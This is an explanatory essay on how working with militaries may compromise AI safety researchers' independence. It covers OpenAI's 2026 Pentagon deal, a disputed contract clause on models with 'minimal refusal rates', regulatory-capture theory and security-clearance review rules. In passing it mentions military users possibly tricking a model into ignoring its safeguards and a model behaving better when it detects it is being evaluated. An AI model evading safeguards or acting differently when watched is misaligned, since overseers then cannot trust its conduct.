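# How Working with Militaries Can Compromise the Independence of AI Safety Researchers

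## Safety researchers inside defense institutions, and what independence means

AI safety researchers study how AI systems fail, deceive or escape human control, and how to prevent these problems. Governments and the public depend on their warnings because few other people can test whether a system behaves as its maker claims. More and more of these researchers work with defense institutions, meaning militaries, defense ministries, and the laboratories, agencies and contractors that work mainly for them. Embedded researchers are those who work within such an institution or on its projects, regardless of who pays them.

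Security rules, contracts and job prospects could change what AI safety researchers who work with militaries study, what they conclude and what they say in public. No known study measures this effect directly, so most of the evidence comes by analogy from older professions that worked with militaries. Working with a military also doesn't prove that a researcher has lost independence. A researcher whose opinion of a system improves after seeing how an army uses it may simply have learned something.

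In February 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to let the US Department of Defense (which has used the name Department of War since September 2025) run its models on classified networks. The deal came within hours of the department's break with OpenAI's rival Anthropic over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28, OpenAI promised to send engineers to help the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop." Alignment is the branch of safety research that tries to make a system pursue the goals people intend for it. Cleared researchers hold security clearances, which let them see classified information and which the government can withdraw.

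### What the cleared researchers are for

OpenAI gives its personnel in the loop two purposes. The first is to help check that the department stays within three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as a social credit system. To keep the department within these limits, OpenAI relies mainly on the contract, existing law, and a cloud-only deployment behind a "safety stack". The stack is a set of safeguards that OpenAI runs itself, including classifiers that flag forbidden uses. The company says its personnel provide "additional assurance". The second purpose is to help improve the systems over time.

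The researchers appear only in OpenAI's own summary of the deal. The contract clauses it has published cover what the department may do with the models and don't mention them. If a researcher comes to believe that a military user is crossing a red line, she can presumably tell a colleague who holds the same clearance. OpenAI does not say whether she may tell a manager who lacks that clearance, the company's board, a committee of Congress or a journalist.

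It also does not say whether she could stop anything. The remedy OpenAI names is for the company to terminate the contract if the government breaks it. The published clauses also allow "all lawful purposes". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, asked which provision would control if the safety stack blocked a lawful use, and concluded that the answer was in unpublished contract language. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract, according to a CNBC report cited in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026).

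Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote about the deal in a personal capacity in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). He said he would rather OpenAI kept away from work on weapons or spying, but he thought the contract supplied the necessary conditions for success, though it was too soon to know whether they were sufficient. He wrote that classified settings make abuse much harder to detect and that clearances make safeguards more complicated to build. He accepted that "not everything can be reported" but argued that OpenAI should at least be public about the process.

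Barak's readers questioned how much people in the loop would see. In the comments on the copy of *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that he posted to the forum LessWrong, one reader doubted that the department would tell OpenAI's engineers if it tricked a model into ignoring its safeguards. The reader added that if the service kept no records of users' queries, OpenAI would have no other way to find out. Another commenter pointed out that surveillance can look like ordinary data analysis to anyone who lacks the context. Barak replied that *mass* surveillance would require getting around the safeguards on a large scale without being caught, though he agreed that detecting it would take different methods from those OpenAI uses for biological or cyber misuse. The first reader also asked whether Barak had read the full contract, which his reply did not address.

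Senator Elizabeth Warren, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, put much the same questions to other companies. On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with eight AI companies for work on its classified networks, and on July 6 Warren (2026) wrote to the heads of seven of them, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. She asked how much of the queries, data and outputs their cleared staff could see inside a classified system that keeps each project's information separate. She also asked whether safety and alignment researchers had to be involved before any military use or whether the department could inform the company afterwards, and whether the company could end a use that its safety team thought had crossed a red line. Consulting researchers beforehand gives them a chance to object before the use takes place, whereas researchers who are told later can at most review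 a record of it.

There is a real case for having safety researchers inside defense institutions. Those who stay outside keep their freedom to speak, but they may see little of how the military uses AI and so have very little to report. Transformer, though scathing about OpenAI's deal as a whole, granted that engineers working alongside the Pentagon arguably give the company a better view of how the military uses its models than Anthropic would have had. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

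### The contract papers

The February deal grew out of earlier ones. In 2025 the department signed a defense contract with each of four AI companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. In September 2026 the news site The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of paperwork from those contracts and their later amendments. It had obtained the pages, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that gives the public a right to request government records.

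The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* dates the four contracts to July 2025 and values them at up to $200 million each. OpenAI's came slightly earlier, since the Pentagon's award notice, which the contract database HigherGov reproduces, is from June. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

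Much of what the companies agreed to provide was expertise. All four contracts provide for sharing information in both directions. The department could give the companies test datasets drawn from military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on those plans and brief officials on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading. Their engineers and policy experts would join the military in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as games. Google was also to lead seminars on responsible AI and brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use the technology.

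The provision closest to safety research covers "risk forecasting". The companies were to predict the dangers their future models might bring, so that the department could avoid surprises and reduce the risks. This is ordinary work for a safety team, and a military about to adopt these systems has good reason to want it. But the forecasters work for the companies selling the models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies reporting on the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest, and that independent assessors should do the work. The contract sends the forecasts to the Pentagon, and nothing in The Intercept's account indicates that anyone else must receive them.

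OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026, which covers the classified networks, goes further than the 2025 papers. It provides for company engineers to work within the military and help government staff set up and use the system. The engineers may also be deployed to combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. The amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full.

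The contract's oversight section would be a natural place to explain what the cleared researchers may look at and to whom they report, but outsiders can't tell whether it does. The documents released on Google and xAI contain no oversight section. This is only weak evidence that those companies accepted less oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks when it published.

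### The disputed refusal clause

One passage in the papers directly concerns the work of safety researchers. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that an updated version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, required the company, among other things, to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A model refuses when it declines a request, usually on safety grounds. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for instance, declined to rank targets for a drone strike.

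OpenAI denies agreeing to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not include it. The denial fits OpenAI's February statement that it was not giving the department models with the "guardrails off" and would not remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

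The Intercept had reasons to think otherwise. Its request covered only final, signed documents and excluded drafts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit also confirmed to The Intercept that the version with the refusal clause was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

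Both sides' accounts indicate that the department asked for such a model, since OpenAI says the department proposed the wording. It is still unclear whether OpenAI accepted that wording for a time. Bliss's statement covers only active contracts, so it would be true even if the clause had been in force for three weeks in February. Evans's statement that OpenAI "has never agreed" to such language would be false in that case. The signed amendment of February 27 could help settle the question, but the government has redacted all the text under the same heading in that document.

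A model that refuses few requests is not necessarily unsafe. An officer who asks about explosives or enemy missiles usually has a legitimate reason, but a model built for the public may refuse anyway. Khlaaf, however, took few refusals to mean that the model probably had few or no safeguards. Which reading is right depends on which requests the model was supposed to stop refusing, and the papers do not specify them. A safety researcher who had worked on the mission models would know, but might not be free to say.

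### How researchers become involved

OpenAI's cleared researchers are company employees, which is one of several arrangements. The pressures on a researcher depend on who pays them and what the defense institution can take away from them.

A company employee with a security clearance answers both to her employer, which pays her and wants to satisfy the customer, and to the government, which controls her access to the work. If she loses her clearance, she may keep her job but not the project. If she upsets the customer, her employer has a reason to reassign her. She can recognize these risks without a threat from either. Barak's post shows that an employee of such a company can still publish misgivings about a military deal, at least about its public terms.

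A contractor sells work directly to the institution, alone or through a small firm, and has no large company to support her. The contract sets the tasks, and the institution decides whether to offer another. A grant holder, typically at a university or a nonprofit, has more freedom because she usually proposes her own project and publishes the results. Her difficulty is in choosing what to propose, because a defense institution that pays for research into military AI has an interest in what that research concludes. This kind of funding is called stakeholder funding.

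Government employees work under a chain of command, and their superiors can close their office or reassign them. In 2025 DefenseScoop reported on cuts to the Pentagon's office for operational testing and on questions about whether the Pentagon's central AI office still had anyone working on responsible AI. In The Intercept's March article, a former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI asked whether a one-star general could report military misuse of OpenAI's systems up the chain without the defense secretary reassigning that general. A civilian researcher several grades below the general has less protection.

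Unpaid advisers have no salary to lose, but they receive access, briefings and some standing, which they keep only if they are invited back. They often have paid work elsewhere, so their outside interests can also influence the institution. A temporary government post raises the same problem. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) questioned the award of a $200 million contract to Elon Musk's company xAI, noting that Musk had had access to sensitive contracting and national security data as a special government employee, a category for people who serve for a limited time. Warren asked whether Musk had received undue consideration but did not show that he had. Musk is not a safety researcher, but a safety researcher who advises a ministry while holding shares in an AI company would face the same question on a smaller scale.

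People also move between government bodies and the firms those bodies buy from or oversee, a pattern known as the revolving door. OpenAI has examples at senior level. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, managed the White House's response to Edward Snowden's disclosure of the National Security Agency's surveillance programs, and one of its board members directed that agency from 2018 to 2024. Transformer cited these careers as reasons to doubt that the company would want to resist the Pentagon, but they are equally reasons to think that it understands its customer. The revolving door matters for researchers because a job that a researcher might want in five years can influence her before anyone has offered it.

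### Conflict of interest, capture and independence

A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could sway a professional duty, whether or not it does. The reporting on OpenAI's deal contains two mild cases. The Intercept's March article quoted Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, who said he did not believe some of OpenAI's assurances. Four days after the article's date, The Intercept added that Carson had co-founded a political fundraising group partly financed by Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. The Intercept has also been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024, which it discloses to readers. Carson may be right about the contract, and these interests don't change the contents of the documents. Disclosing them is meant to help readers decide how much checking the claims need.

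Capture is a more serious charge than a conflict of interest. A person is captured when the interests of the body they are supposed to oversee or advise repeatedly distort how they carry out a public duty. A conflict of interest exists as soon as someone signs a contract or buys shares. Capture shows only over a series of decisions, and establishing it requires some idea of what the person would have decided without the tie. A safety researcher who once clears a system that later fails has made a mistake. If she clears one doubtful system after another, always in her sponsor's favor, and colleagues with the same evidence but no such tie would not have cleared them, it begins to look like capture.

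Capture damages independence, which has three parts. *Agenda* is the freedom to choose one's own questions, *judgment* is the freedom to reach one's own conclusions, and *voice* is the freedom to state them publicly. A researcher can lose any of these and keep the rest. Suppose one chooses to test whether a model behaves better when it detects that it is being evaluated. She runs the tests on a classified system, finds that it does, and reports this to the officers in charge without softening it. She then learns that the result is secret, so she has lost her voice but kept her agenda and judgment. A university researcher who publishes everything he writes may still have given up part of his agenda if he dropped a project on failures in targeting software because he expected no sponsor to fund it.

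The parts of independence also differ in how easily an outsider can see the damage. A redaction is visible on the page, and someone can look at a list of funded projects and ask what is missing. Damage to judgment leaves no such trace, and the researcher may not notice it herself, since a conclusion that has drifted feels like any other. The published parts of OpenAI's arrangement partly describe the agenda of its cleared researchers, who are to watch three red lines and improve the systems. They don't address the researchers' voice, and no contract could specify much about their judgment.

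Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether a researcher has been honestly persuaded or has lost her independent judgment. Suppose a researcher who has publicly criticized a military AI program accepts a clearance and defends the program a year later, explaining that she has now seen its safeguards and that they are good. Most of her critics cannot examine the evidence, as they could in open science, to decide whether it justifies the change. They can only ask whether her views keep shifting in the direction that suits the institution, and whether other cleared people with less to gain from it have come to agree with her.

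## What theories of regulatory capture predict

Economists and political scientists have argued for decades over whether government regulators who seem to side with the industries they oversee have been captured or honestly persuaded. They have worked out how an industry might influence its regulators and what would prove that it had. Most of their theories concern officials who set prices or grant permits, so they apply only in part to safety researchers, but they do suggest when someone whose job is to find fault is likely to keep quiet.

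### From Stigler to a stricter definition

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Many economists had assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. According to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, he reasoned that firms want the state to use its coercive power on their behalf, above all to keep out competitors, and that politicians want votes and campaign money. A firm with millions at stake in a rule will work hard to influence it, while each voter loses too little to bother following it. Other scholars had already described agencies that served the industries they regulated, and Stigler explained this pattern by ordinary incentives.

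His evidence was weaker than his theory. He found, for example, that states with longer railroad hauls allowed heavier trucks. He inferred that railroads with short routes, which faced more competition from trucks, had obtained stricter limits on them. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states with long hauls may have fewer people for heavy trucks to put at risk, which could also explain their higher weight limits.

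Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, proposed a definition strict enough to rule out guesses of this kind. For them, capture occurs when regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards what the regulated industry wants, through the industry's own "intent and action". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

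- state what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough that critics could show them to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

A motive is not enough to prove capture, and neither is the fact that the industry gained, since a rule that serves the public can also be profitable. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would come to see things the railroads' way as it aged, and that it would meanwhile satisfy the public's demand for supervision. The letter proves only that one interested observer expected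 the railroads to capture the commission, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that they did.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under *weak* capture, an industry's influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under *strong* capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. They add *corrosive* capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, and think this is now more common than the kind Stigler described. The nearest equivalent in safety research would be an easier test or a lower pass mark. A test somewhat biased in the military's favour might still leave the public safer than no test.

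By these standards, many well-known cases look doubtful. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter conclude that past claims of capture "have often been greatly exaggerated". In 1927, for instance, the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later writers took this as a favor to established stations that feared competition. Moss and a colleague reexamined the record and found essentially no evidence that broadcasters had exerted improper influence. Listeners and manufacturers had also supported the refusal. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, is a harder case because some of its officials did take bribes and gifts. But Christopher Carrigan, who studied the agency for the same volume, found that voters and elected politicians had also wanted it to put energy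 production first, so the corruption doesn't account for that policy.

Philip Wallach, a critic of the book, thinks the standard is close to impossible to meet. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, he notes that Carpenter and Moss can't name any case that meets it without controversy. The closest they come is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to American air routes, but they call the proof elusive even there. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases because they believe false accusations are currently the more common mistake. Failure to prove capture by this standard is therefore only weak evidence that a researcher is independent.

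### A model of bought silence

Stigler said little about what happens inside an agency. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole addressed this with a three-level model, and *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a survey of the field, uses a similar model to explain how influence works. A *principal* at the top, such as Congress, needs to know something about an *agent* at the bottom, such as an electricity company, but cannot observe it. A *supervisor* between them, such as a regulator, looks for evidence on the principal's behalf. In a simple version, the supervisor can hide the evidence she finds but cannot invent any.

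Suppose a regulator finds that a company's costs are lower than it claims. If she reports this, Congress will cut the company's prices and the company will lose an amount D. The company would therefore spend up to D to keep her quiet. But because it has to hide its favors, each dollar it spends is worth only k dollars to her, where k is less than 1. For example, it might pay her for consulting that nobody needs, or the risk of prosecution might make the favor less attractive to her. The best favor the company can offer is worth kD to her. If Congress pays her a reward s for reporting the evidence, she will report it as long as s is at least kD.

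Suppose D is $10 million and k is 0.3. The company's best offer is worth $3 million to the supervisor, so Congress must pay her at least that much to report honestly. If Congress pays only $2 million, the company can spend $8 million on a favor worth $2.4 million to her. She then hides the truth from Congress and ends up $400,000 better off than if she had been honest, while the company saves $2 million.

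The principal can prevent this by raising the reward, but other methods are cheaper. Stricter gift rules might reduce k to 0.1, and a reward of $1 million would then be enough. The principal can also reduce D, the amount at stake. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) found that the best response to the threat of capture is to give interest groups less to gain or lose from regulation. It also found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from regulation that leaves Congress poorly informed about the industry.

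The same inequality can include conscience. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2021) assume that the supervisor bears a burden, c, when she hides evidence. This burden could include the discomfort of lying as well as the work of covering it up. She then reports honestly if s + c is at least kD, and if c alone is larger than kD, the principal doesn't need to pay her anything.

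### A weapons program as the agent

The model can also describe a safety researcher, with the public as principal, the researcher as supervisor and a weapons program as agent. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

A researcher tests an AI targeting system and finds that it sometimes mistakes ambulances for military trucks. Reporting this would delay the program at a cost of $50 million (D). The program office can't pay her to keep quiet, but it can renew her contract, give her access to data and recommend her to other offices. These favors are inefficient, so let k be 0.01, which makes them worth $500,000 to her over her career. If she can publish the finding, the standing she gains among her colleagues and perhaps a university post would be worth $600,000 in all, so she reports it.

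If the finding is secret, her outside colleagues never hear of it, and the reward for honesty falls to $200,000, mostly the good opinion of a few people with clearances. The favors are still worth $500,000, so she would gain by softening the report.

Dependence raises the other side of the inequality, kD. Suppose she can publish after all, but years of defense work have left her with no other source of funding. Renewing her contract costs the program no more than before but is worth twice as much to her, so k rises to 0.02 and kD to $1 million, and the $600,000 reward is no longer enough.

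Secrecy can also weaken the incentive to stay silent. A finding that stays in a classified file can't cause a public scandal, so it may cost the program less. If D fell to $15 million while k stayed at 0.01, the favors would be worth only $150,000, and even the smaller reward of $200,000 would keep her honest. Within the military, the soldiers who will have to rely on the system want to know about its faults, and a commander may thank her for finding them. The model predicts trouble mainly when her findings would hurt the people who control her contract.

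### Why a job can work better than a bribe

The simple model ignores the fact that no court will enforce a secret deal. Once the supervisor has hidden the evidence, the agent saves money by breaking its promise, and a supervisor who foresees this will refuse to cooperate. De Chiara and Schwarz ask which kinds of favor can overcome this problem. In their model, one firm deals with a long series of experts, each of whom reports once on whether the firm's product is safe and then looks for a job.

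In this model, a firm can't credibly promise an expert a bribe. Bribes are secret, so the next expert can't see whether the firm paid the last one. The firm therefore loses nothing by cheating, and every expert expects it to cheat. Paying in advance doesn't help either, since an expert who already has the money has no further reason to hide anything. The firm can credibly promise a job because jobs are public. Later experts can see whether it hires lenient experts on good terms, and if it ever fails to, they start reporting honestly, which gives the firm a reason to keep its word.

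The prospect of a job at a firm can influence an expert without anyone proposing a deal. She only has to look at what happened to her predecessors. An investigator will find no incriminating message, and the firm can say, perhaps truthfully, that it hired her for her skill.

The promise is credible only if the firm cares enough about future reports. De Chiara and Schwarz graph a case in which the product is unsafe half the time and experts can hide the evidence in one unsafe case out of five. Approval is worth 20 units to the firm, and hiding evidence costs an expert 0.5. With these values, their formula implies that a firm that values the next period's profit at 90 percent of this period's can credibly promise a salary about 2.8 units above the expert's market wage, which is more than enough to buy silence. A firm that values it at 20 percent can promise about 0.43, which is too little.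 Even the patient firm can't promise anything near 20, because it has to pay the higher salary to every expert who files a clean report, including those who found nothing to hide.

Frequent dealings have much the same effect as patience, because the next report comes sooner. Large defense institutions and contractors deal with outside experts year after year, and in a field as small as AI safety, many people know who got which job. If the model applies there, researchers could learn from a few visible careers which kinds of report are rewarded. It is only a model, though, and studies of real job moves, which later sections discuss, have mixed results. Hiring former officials also makes use of their knowledge, so De Chiara and Schwarz usually prefer a hiring ban that covers only experts whose reports favored the firm to one that covers everyone.

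### Influence without a deal

Influence may not require favors. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) describes a regulator who can either pay to produce her own evidence or pass on the firm's, which is free but less accurate. She passes on the firm's evidence to save the expense, and the firm profits from the inaccuracy. A safety researcher who uses a program office's test data because collecting her own would take a year is in a similar position. In complex fields, however, regulators may have to rely on the industry's information, according to a chapter by Nolan McCarty that Moss and Carpenter summarize. The result can look like capture even when it serves the public better than a ban or no regulation would.

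In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak tries to explain why American bank regulators adopted so many of the banks' positions before the crisis of 2007–2009. Some regulators were probably thinking about future jobs, but many seem to have sincerely believed that lightly regulated markets were good for the public. Kwak describes three ways people can come to share an industry's point of view.

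*Group identity* makes people more willing to accept a position from someone they regard as one of their own. When experimenters divide strangers into groups at random, people are more generous to members of their own group and punish them less. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though the army had assigned them at random. Kwak argues that a regulator who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets will be persuaded by different arguments than one who sees herself as a defender of the little guy. An embedded researcher might likewise come to see herself as part of the unit whose system she is testing.

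*Status* gives a person's views weight even on matters unrelated to the source of the status. In one experiment, players labeled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the labels were effectively random. Bankers drew status from their wealth, their glamour and the support of Nobel Prize-winning economists. A general's status comes from rank, experience of war and knowledge of secrets, but it could have the same effect on a civilian who has none of these.

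*Relationships* make it harder for people to act against those they see regularly. Supermarket cashiers worked faster when a productive colleague sat behind them and could watch, but only if the two often shared shifts. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little" after a friendly meeting with Treasury officials, although the only material benefit was cookies.

Kwak expects these influences to be strongest where overseers resemble the people they oversee and know them socially, where the industry has high status and a purpose the overseers can admire, and where the questions are technical. Military AI work has a purpose that researchers can admire, and it raises technical questions. It is less certain that researchers will resemble the officers they work with, since many have never served and may feel like outsiders, at least at first.

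The evidence for cultural capture is mostly indirect. Small games with strangers can't show how far a professional will bend on a question she has studied for years. Kwak himself says it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a policy, because there are always other explanations for a belief. Carpenter and Moss hold cultural capture to the same standard as any other kind, so they don't count a drift in opinion that the industry never set out to cause. Such a drift could still damage a researcher's judgment. Kwak points out that it may also be harder to undo than a bribe, since an official who sells her decisions would accept a better offer from the other side, while one who has absorbed an outlook often can't tell where it came from. But the close contact that can cause this drift also helps people share information, and a researcher whom officers don't trust may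 learn little from them.

### Economists and the owners of their data

Safety researchers are more like academic experts than like regulators, and Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argues that experts are just as open to capture. *Preventing Economists' Capture* (Zingales 2014) lists the reasons economists usually give for the capture of regulators: regulators need information that the industry controls, their specialized skills are worth most to the industry, and hardly anyone else pays attention to their work. Zingales then shows that most of these reasons apply to economists too.

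Data is the clearest case. Economists compete fiercely to publish, and exclusive data from a company is a great advantage, but to get it they need a reputation for treating their sources well. In The Politic's *An Interview with Luigi Zingales*, Zingales gave the example of Uber and said a company can choose to give its data only to people who study the aspects of its business that it wants to promote. Each of the resulting papers may be accurate while the literature as a whole is too favorable to the company. A defense institution that decides which researchers may test which systems has the same power, and using it would distort what researchers study even if their judgment remained sound.

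A profession can become biased even if none of its members change their views under pressure. Zingales argues that economists' natural audience outside the university is business and government, so the economists whose work that audience likes will become the most prominent. Outside work also pressures academics to be consistent. Lawyers want expert witnesses who have never contradicted themselves in print, which discourages academics who want that work from changing their minds.

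As evidence of capture, Zingales reports that papers favorable to management are more likely to be published in economics journals and to be cited, and that business school professors write more of them. These patterns are consistent with capture but don't establish it, because favorable papers might be better on average, or business schools might attract people who already admire managers. Zingales also recalls that the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac commissioned papers from famous economists. One used historical data to estimate the chance of a shock as severe as the one in the companies' capital rules at "substantially less than one in 500,000". The government had to rescue both companies in 2008. The estimate now looks badly wrong, but that doesn't prove the payment caused the error.

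Zingales thinks the capture of economists is far from complete, and his reasons suggest which safety researchers are better protected. Economists who work with public data depend less on companies, and those who write for a wide audience have other sources of recognition. But writing for a wide audience may tempt economists to attack business, since there is plenty of demand for such attacks. Similarly, a safety researcher whose followers expect her to denounce the military has a stake in reaching that conclusion.

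### Where the comparison with regulators strains

Safety researchers usually lack a regulator's power to forbid things, and a military that dislikes their advice can often ignore it. This gives the military less reason to capture them, at least as a way to change a decision. But a defense institution could still point to its safety researchers as reassurance, whether or not anyone acts on their findings. Olney similarly thought the railroad commission was useful partly because it satisfied the public while supervising very little.

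The roles are also less distinct than in the three-level model, where the principal rewards honesty and the agent pays for silence. A military that hires a safety researcher is her client, the subject of her research and often her only source of information. It may both reward her for finding a fault and resent her for it. How it treats her probably depends on which office she reports to, since an office that tests weapons has more reason to want faults found than the office developing them.

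The public interest is also harder to define in defense. Most people agree that an electricity company should not overcharge, but they disagree about how much risk an army should accept from an AI system that might protect its soldiers. The military, unlike a company, answers to an elected government. A study of mine safety in Carpenter and Moss's volume found that inspectors' leniency depended partly on who had won the last election, and Wallach argues that such shifts differ from obedience to the industry. A safety researcher who moves towards an elected government's defense policy has not obviously moved away from the public interest, though she may have departed from her own professional standards.

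### Learning or capture?

The main objection to a charge of capture is that the person may simply have learned something. Wallach makes the same objection to a study of rulemaking at the Department of Transportation, which inferred capture partly from the industry's consistent influence on the rules. He says the data would have looked the same if business had won the arguments on their merits. He also warns that accusers can use the word "capture" to end a debate by dismissing anyone who defends a policy as a tool of special interests. A critic who responds to a favorable report on a military system by pointing to its author's security clearance has not addressed whether the report is right about the system.

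Learning and capture can also happen together. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* models an industry whose efforts change an official's outlook and also give her information that improves her decisions. The chance of winning her over gives the industry a reason to produce more of that information. A researcher who spends a year with a military unit may therefore become both better informed and less impartial, and it is useful to ask how much of any change in their views comes from learning and how much from capture.

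One clue to whether a researcher is learning or being captured is whether her opinions ever become less favorable. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a program's safeguards work, and expects a good briefing to raise this to 80 percent and a bad one to lower it to 20 percent. Her expectations are consistent only if she considers both briefings equally likely. If she can predict that she will become more favorable whatever she sees, she isn't learning from what she sees. The test is less decisive for a group. If twenty researchers enter twenty programs and all become more favorable, outsiders may have been too pessimistic. But once that pattern became known, outsiders who trusted it would adjust their views, and later recruits should then change theirs less. If each new group shifts as far as the last, the shift probably has some cause other than the correction of outsiders'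 pessimism.

Comparing her with two other groups would help show why a researcher's view changed. Congressional staff with clearances, for example, may see the same evidence without depending on the institution, while employees of the same contractor who work on unrelated products depend on it but never see the evidence. If only those who see the evidence come to share her new view, she has probably learned something. If only those who depend on the institution share it, the dependence is the more likely cause.

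The scope and timing of a researcher's change of opinion also help show what caused it. If she has seen good safeguards on one targeting system, she has reason to think better of that system, and perhaps of similar ones, but not of military AI in general. A change that followed a test may reflect the results, but one that began when she signed the contract, before she had seen anything, needs another explanation. If she drops the new opinion soon after the contract ends, without any new evidence, she probably held it because of the contract.

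Even a researcher who passes all these tests may be wrong if the institution chose which evidence she saw. Her reasoning would be honest, and by Carpenter and Moss's standard she might not be captured, but her conclusion would still lean towards the institution. To detect this, someone has to ask what she requested and did not receive. She can help by writing down, before she starts, which evidence she needs to see and which results would change her mind.

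## Security clearances and the duty to submit writing for review

An American safety researcher's security clearance, and the agreements she signs to use it, determine how much she has to keep secret and therefore how much credit she can get for an honest report. Some of her duties end when she leaves the job, but others last for life.

### How a clearance works

A government agency, or a contractor approved for classified work, must sponsor anyone applying for a US security clearance, and can do so only for a specific job that requires access to classified information. An AI company that wants cleared safety researchers on a military project therefore needs its customer to agree that the project requires them. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire on topics including relatives abroad, debts and drug use. Investigators check the answers, and officials decide whether to trust the applicant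 with classified information. Foreign citizens rarely qualify, which excludes many AI researchers.

A security clearance makes a researcher eligible to see secrets up to a certain level. *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines* (Niemeyer, 2021), an appeals court ruling on the review of former officials' writing, describes three levels. The release of Confidential information could damage national security, the release of Secret information could damage it seriously, and the release of Top Secret information could cause "exceptionally grave damage". Material that comes from intelligence sources and methods may also count as *sensitive compartmented information* (SCI), which requires separate approval. Even with the necessary clearance and approval, a researcher sees only what her work requires. If she is cleared to test one targeting program, she may know nothing about a similar program, including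 whether someone has already found the same fault in it.

Before a researcher sees classified information, she signs a nondisclosure agreement called Standard Form 312. She promises never to reveal classified information to anyone without authorization, during the job "and at all times thereafter". If she needs access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), she also signs Form 4414. It requires her to submit writing for review to the agency that gave her access if the writing contains SCI, if it describes activities related to SCI, or if she has reason to believe it derives from SCI. This duty covers fiction and lasts for life. Form 312 has no general review requirement.

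However, the agencies have their own rules, which can apply to people who never saw SCI. The table summarizes these rules as Niemeyer described them in 2021.

| Agency | What current and former staff must submit | Time for review |
|---|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Anything that mentions the CIA, or intelligence on a subject where the author had classified access | Usually 30 days, longer for long or complex work |
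| Department of Defense | Official information about military matters, national security or subjects of significant concern to the department | Authors should send papers at least 10 working days before publication, and books at least 30 |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Anything that might not comply with the agency's publication rules | A goal of 25 days |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Anything that discusses the office, the intelligence agencies or national security | 30 days, "as priorities and resources allow" |

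The Department of Defense's rules matter most to safety researchers because they cover contractors who have had access to the department's information and facilities. The department defines "official information" to include anything that relates to information under its control. Reviewers check the text for secrets and for compliance with national and departmental policy, and they can withhold information to protect a "legitimate government interest" other than national security. The Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University that campaigns for narrower rules, objects that this lets reviewers suppress information that has nothing to do with security.

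When a researcher leaves a classified job, she immediately loses access to classified information. A new sponsor can often reinstate her clearance if she moves quickly to another job that needs one. She must still honor her secrecy agreements even if she never does classified work again.

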